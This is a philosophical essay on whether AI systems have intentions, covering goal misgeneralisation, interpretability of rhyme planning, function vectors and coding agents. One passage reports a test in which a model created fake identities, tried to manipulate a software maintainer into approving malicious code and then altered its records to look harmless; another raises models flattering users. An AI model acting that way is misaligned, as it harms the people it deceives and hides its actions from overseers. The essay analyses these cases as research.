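The same difficulty arises with humming for its own sake. A radio could supply the tune, but not her humming. The definitions work best when the result is separate from the action and something else could have caused it. They can assign utility to the action itself to represent that someone values it, but they can't provide a test for this like the one for the coin.

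### What the definitions take for granted

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions are consistent with Okrent's view. They assume an agent with beliefs and preferences, which already has intentions in his broad sense, and define which results it intends in the narrow sense. Ward and colleagues explicitly distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentional mental states in general, and define only the first. A program could apply these definitions, just as a computer can derive formulas about obligation, but it would need the agent's beliefs and utilities as inputs.

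However, the definitions do more than restate ends in mathematical terms. The woman's utilities rank whole outcomes, such as having the coin after three steps and a bell, without specifying that she crossed the hall for the coin. The definition derives this from her preferences and her beliefs about causes. If the definition is right, the difference between an end and a side effect follows from what she wants and believes, so we don't have to take it as basic, though Wilson and Sehon might think we do.

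Kenton and colleagues pose a bigger problem for Okrent's argument because they don't start with beliefs or utilities. When they require that a mouse be aware of a change in the ice, they mean only that it can learn from repeated trials. If acting for an end is just adapting in this way, then a program that learns the effects of its own moves could guarantee that a machine acts for an end, which would refute the second step of that argument.

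Okrent's best reply concerns mistakes. The proof that the algorithm finds the right goals assumes that agents always choose the best option, but real agents make mistakes, as when a lion misjudges the wind or a person takes a wrong turn. MacDermott and colleagues allow for imperfect agents. Their mouse goes the wrong way one time in five, and they treat this as limited competence in getting cheese. But the mouse might just like a change now and then, in which case it makes no mistakes. A more detailed experiment might show that it goes the other way only when it has just eaten, or only when the smell is faint. We would count the first as a change in what it wants and the second as an error, because a hungry mouse *should* go towards the cheese even when it can hardly smell it.

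## What present AI systems show

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), describes a real counterpart to the machine in the corridor, whose coin always lay next to the wall. The researchers trained a neural network to play a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The network earned a reward when the character reached a coin, which lay at the far right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the character still got past the obstacles, but it usually headed for the end of the level and ignored the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but uses its competence to reach something other than what its trainers rewarded.

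As in the corridor, moving the coin showed that the network wasn't steering towards coins, but it didn't show whether the network was steering towards the end of the level or merely moving right. Testing it on a level that ended on the left might distinguish the two. Calling the behaviour "misgeneralisation" also means judging it by the trainers' standard. If the network's end was to reach the right-hand wall, it made no mistake in pursuing that end.

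In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues later looked inside a similar network, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top right-hand corner. They found eleven channels (groups of artificial neurons) that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly redirect the network by altering the activity in those channels. This is a better reason to speak of a goal than behaviour alone, because the same internal state indicates a place and steers the network towards it. But the network pursued more than one goal, depending on the maze.

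### Bare models, assistants and agents

For language models, the answers to these questions may depend on how developers have trained a model and what they have connected it to. A *bare model* has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Millière and Buckner describe it as a completion engine that can't reliably follow instructions. To turn it into an *assistant*, developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked. An *agent* is usually an assistant that a program runs in a loop, with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and sometimes a memory that outlasts the conversation.

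Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that even a bare model can represent the goals of whoever probably wrote the text it is continuing, and that these representations influence what it generates. If the text is the start of a tenant's letter about a broken boiler, a plausible continuation will press for a repair, so it helps to represent the writer as wanting one. Given the start of the landlord's reply, the same model may produce excuses for the delay. In both cases the goal belongs to an imagined writer. Similarly, a novelist can work out what her villain wants without wanting it herself. She also has an end of her own, such as finishing the book, but Andreas's findings don't show that a bare model has one. He claimed only that such models could be building blocks for systems that act intentionally.

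A model can represent a goal without acting on it, so finding a goal represented inside a model doesn't show that the model pursues it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied messages whose literal content differs from what the sender is trying to accomplish. In six models from four families, internal activity carried information about the sender's aim even when the message never stated it. The models had learned to represent this aim during their initial training on text, but they differed in whether their responses took account of it.

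### What agents do

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests an agent by having it find its way to a target on a two-dimensional grid. The researchers varied the size of the grid, the density of obstacles and the structure of the goal, and compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones. Its performance varied with the task's difficulty but held up when changes to the task left its difficulty the same. An agent that had only memorised routes would probably have failed on changes such as mirroring a grid it could solve.

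This is much better evidence than a hundred runs down the same corridor. But the experimenters gave the agent its target, so the test measures how well it pursues a goal that somebody else set. Poor results are also hard to interpret, since the agent may be pursuing the target incompetently or not pursuing it at all.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), discuss a 2024 study of economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. One version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers as the proposer after playing the responder. A later version didn't change its offers, but it asked for a smaller share as the responder if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the models can use game theory to deal with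 other agents. But the results may show only that earlier text influences later text. Playing the responder first doesn't change how much a proposer gains from an accepted offer, though it might remind a person which offers responders will accept.

Agents that write software provide stronger evidence. In 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* said that language models probably lacked sustained, hierarchically structured intentions, such as a lecturer's intention to teach her students and, as part of that, to explain an objection to utilitarianism. But Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a large task into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. If we ask why such an agent opened a certain file, we can answer that it did so to correct a function, in order to make a test pass, in order to finish the program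 the user asked for. These answers connect means to ends in the same way as the answers to Anscombe's questions about the man at the light switch.

Some agents have also used means that nobody seems to have suggested to them. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. The disclosure concerned Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. During a cybersecurity test, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

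It is hard to describe these steps without saying what each was for. But Fourie calls the incident anecdotal evidence that AI systems pursue goals nobody programmed into them, and it is a record of only one run. We would learn more from repeating the test with small changes. If the model altered its earlier activity only when somebody could stop it, that would be good evidence that it did so to avoid interference. If it altered the activity regardless, it might have been reproducing a pattern from stories about hackers. Even with the first result, the main goal would still be one that the testers had assigned.

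### Planning a rhyme

Behaviour doesn't show whether a model represents a result before producing it. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) said that large models probably plan in some implicit way when they produce language. Researchers have since found more direct evidence.

In 2025, a team at Anthropic studied how its assistant, Claude, completes a rhyming couplet. The philosopher Iwan Williams describes the experiment in the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers found that an internal feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had generated any of the second. This feature influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so Claude did not write the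 line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

This ability isn't limited to large commercial models like Claude. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) added a vector (a list of numbers) to a model's internal activity at the end of a line of verse. This changed the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words before it. They got similar results with answers to questions, and found the effect in models with as few as a billion parameters.

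These findings bear on two problems in the philosophy of action. Davidson's climber had a desire that caused his hand to loosen but didn't guide it. The feature for "rabbit" comes closer to guidance, because it also shapes the words that lead up to the result. The experiments also suggest how a machine's activity could be directed at something that never comes about. If somebody had switched Claude off after the word "starving", the feature would already have shaped the line up to that point, though Claude would never have written "rabbit".

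However, the feature might be a prediction instead of a plan. A person who predicts that her friend's poem will end in "rabbit" isn't aiming at that ending. We can usually tell predicting from aiming in people, because predicting a friend's poem doesn't help to write it. A language model generates text from its predictions, so a state that predicts a word also helps to produce it.

### Williams's criteria

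In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Williams compares states inside language models with five features that philosophers have associated with intentions. His abstract on PhilPeople calls the result mixed. The features are:

1. Intentions direct behaviour. A belief that there is beer in the fridge should fit the contents of the fridge, while an intention to put beer there is supposed to change them.
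2. They can concern the next moment or a time many years away.
3. They can be as specific as a dancer's next movement or as abstract as getting a well-paid job.
4. They involve commitment, which rules out incompatible courses of action and lasts unless there is a good reason to reconsider.
5. They play a part in planning, by prompting a search for means and excluding other plans.

His other candidate, besides features like the one for "rabbit", is the function vector. If we give a model pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", followed by the word "up", it answers "down". Researchers extracted a vector from the model's activity while it handled such pairs, then added it to the activity of a model processing only the word "common". The model produced "rare". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports similarly strong effects across a range of tasks and models, and finds that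 adding two vectors together can sometimes trigger a more complex task.

A function vector seems fairly abstract, since the same one produces different words for different inputs, but it may be specific to a question format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that they were nearly perpendicular. A person who intends to give the opposite of a word can do so in either format. The function vector may be less like that intention than like a habit formed for one type of exam.

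Williams thinks both candidates direct behaviour in the sense that they cause the model to produce a certain output. But on a stronger notion of function, like Millikan's, a state's function is what it was selected to do. During initial training, a bare model predicts existing text and doesn't generate any, so training may have selected the feature for predicting words, with the ability to produce them as a side effect. Williams suggests that other kinds of training do involve generating text, and training on rankings of an assistant's responses seems to be one of them. An assistant might therefore have states whose function is to direct behaviour, even if the bare model's states do so only as a side effect.

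He thinks the rhyme is good evidence of planning but that the models do worst on commitment. Someone who intends to spend her only week of holiday in Denmark doesn't also intend, less strongly, to spend it in Thailand. But when the feature for "rabbit" became active, features for other possible endings, such as "habit", were active too, and all of them influenced the line. A program then picks a word at random according to the model's final probabilities, so if "rabbit" has a probability of 0.7 and "habit" 0.2, about seven poems in ten will end in "rabbit".

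The main difficulty would remain without the random choice. If the program always picked the most probable word, every poem would end in "rabbit", but the rival features would still have been active along the way. A better defence of the models is that the words already written can help settle the ending. Once Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving", "habit" no longer fits, and every later step builds on those words. People also often begin a sentence without having decided how it will end.

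A coding agent often writes out a list of steps and then follows it. The list stays in its context, where it can play the roles that Bratman gave to intentions. Experimenters could test how far this amounts to commitment by giving the agent trivial reasons to abandon the list and then serious ones. If it abandoned the list as readily for trivial reasons as for serious ones, the list would be working more like a suggestion than a commitment.

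*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises a more general objection to identifying intentions by looking inside a model, arguing that in central cases this method faces "ecological worries". One reasonable worry of this sort is that a vector may have a striking effect when an experimenter inserts it but play a smaller part in the model's ordinary operation. It therefore seems best to look for states that also explain what the model does when nobody interferes.

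### Frankish's chat game

To give chatbots the benefit of the doubt, Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, relies on Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them helps us predict what it does. He asked ChatGPT several questions about Balzac's wedding, including where the bride was that day and where a fan of Balzac should go to see the town where he married. The answers were consistent with one another, and Frankish thinks we could have predicted them only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

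Beliefs don't produce action without desires, so he then asks what a chatbot is trying to achieve. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and no richer ones than prediction requires.
2. A chatbot has no needs that informing, advising or warning people would satisfy.
3. We can predict its responses just as well by attributing to it a single desire, to play the "chat game".
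4. So this is its only basic desire.

Frankish calls chatbots "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". He argues that a chatbot never really advises anyone, because it is only making a move in the chat game. This game has one player, who has to give responses that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation: informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

On Frankish's generous assumptions, a chatbot still satisfies Okrent's first premise, because a system with one desire acts for an end. The argument from needs is also weak, since Frankish attributes a desire to play chess to a chess computer, which has no needs either. If a system can have that desire without needs, a lack of needs doesn't rule out a desire to inform people. The case against attributing this further desire has to rest on parsimony, because the desire wouldn't help us predict anything.

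That may be true of a chatbot that only produces text. But Frankish explains that we attribute more desires to people because their words belong to a much larger pattern of behaviour, most of which isn't linguistic. A coding agent's words also belong to such a pattern, though a smaller one. It may say that a test is failing, open the relevant file, change it and run the test again. To predict its next step, we need to know that it is trying to make the test pass, because "It wants to play the chat game" is too general. So Frankish's reasoning seems to support attributing more goals to agents than to the chatbots he was discussing.

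Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. By contrast, Williams and several co-authors argue in a paper on artificial artists that some generative models may have all three kinds of intentions that philosophers have thought necessary for making art. The two conclusions may be compatible, since it might be harder to intend to use a word with its usual meaning than to intend to produce a certain picture.

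### An open verdict

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models have the representations. One of their main examples is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained a second program to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's internal activity, and this program was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The network's training also included no games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, yet it did as well on those games as on the rest.

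This is good evidence that the network represented the board. But it had learned to continue games with legal moves, and the result doesn't show that it was trying to win. Okrent needs evidence of dispositions to act for ends, and Goldstein and Levinstein think the question of such dispositions is open.

The competence of coding agents is evidence that they have dispositions to act for ends, but there are three complications. Users set the goals, so any desires we attribute to an agent depend on its instructions. Many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Several sources shape what an agent does, including its training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and these may not form a coherent set of goals.

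A serious worry about attributing intentions to present AI models is that a slight change in a question can change their behaviour a great deal. One possible response is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one wants to beat a user at chess and another wants to write a poem. This isn't absurd, since an agent can have an end for only an afternoon. But the agent would then be something like the conversation, and it would be a mistake to ask what *the model* wants.

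The other response is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the different outputs. A model that contradicts itself may then be saying what it thinks the user wants to hear. But almost any reply could count as an attempt to please somebody, so to test this we would need cases where pleasing the user requires doing the job badly, just as Langosco and colleagues had to separate the coin from the end of the level.

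Goldstein and Levinstein also answer the objection that a model can't revise its beliefs because its weights usually stay fixed after training. They reply that it can still learn from what appears in its context, at least until the conversation ends. The same reply helps with the parallel objection about goals. An agent that finds one tool broken can switch to another, so its behaviour depends on the results of its actions even though its weights don't change.

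Some philosophers think such evidence is irrelevant to whether a system is an agent. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros deny that current language models are agents, because they don't meet three conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help, its norms must come from the conditions of its own existence, and it must actively regulate its exchanges with its environment. A model that uses tools comes closer to meeting the last condition than a model alone. The condition about norms is harder to meet, because failing a programming task doesn't threaten the system's existence. If this condition is right, better performance won't make these systems agents. But it is hard to say exactly which ends belong to a system itself, as the earlier cases of the unsuccessful hunger striker and the swamp lion illustrate.

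### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects the idea that language models make real choices. His argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
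4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. So they aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

He uses "intrinsic intentionality" to mean aboutness that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. A thermometer's reading, by contrast, is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. His conclusion could be true even if language models had intentions, because a lion intends to catch a buffalo but isn't morally responsible for killing it. Only the fourth step bears on Okrent's question.

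Keshet supports that step partly by arguing that probabilistic input-output mappings fully characterise how these systems work. In his view, computing probabilities for the next token and sampling from them involves no deliberation or commitment. He adds that reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, only do more of this computing and sampling.

Keshet is right that picking a token at random isn't choosing, but it doesn't follow that a system that works this way never chooses, just as being made of paper doesn't stop a banknote from being money. Here he seems to move from the definitional question to the instance question. He also allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised, so he can't hold that a system lacks it whenever the system can be completely described in other terms.

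Keshet has other arguments for his fourth step, which concern what these particular systems lack. One is that they learn from text and have no contact with the things the text is about. He extends this to models that process images and sound, arguing that text still dominates what they generate. This is an empirical claim about how well current models use their inputs, so it could be true of one model and false of another that computes probabilities in the same way. It is also less clearly true of an agent that changes a program and then sees whether the program runs.

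Another argument is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. If so, that is a good reason to deny that the model is committed to either claim. But a debating coach might also argue both sides on different days, so the contradiction alone doesn't show a lack of commitment. A better test would be to show both statements to an agent that has a memory, then see whether it revises one and whether the revision affects what it does afterwards.

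Keshet also says there is no evidence that these systems attribute their outputs to themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, provides a little evidence that they do. The researchers inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's activity and asked the model about its own state. In some situations, models detected the inserted concept and identified it correctly. Some could also use their earlier internal states to tell their own outputs from words that the researchers had put into their replies. This is part of what Keshet says is missing, but it falls short of commitment, because a speaker can recognise words as her own and still refuse to stand by them.
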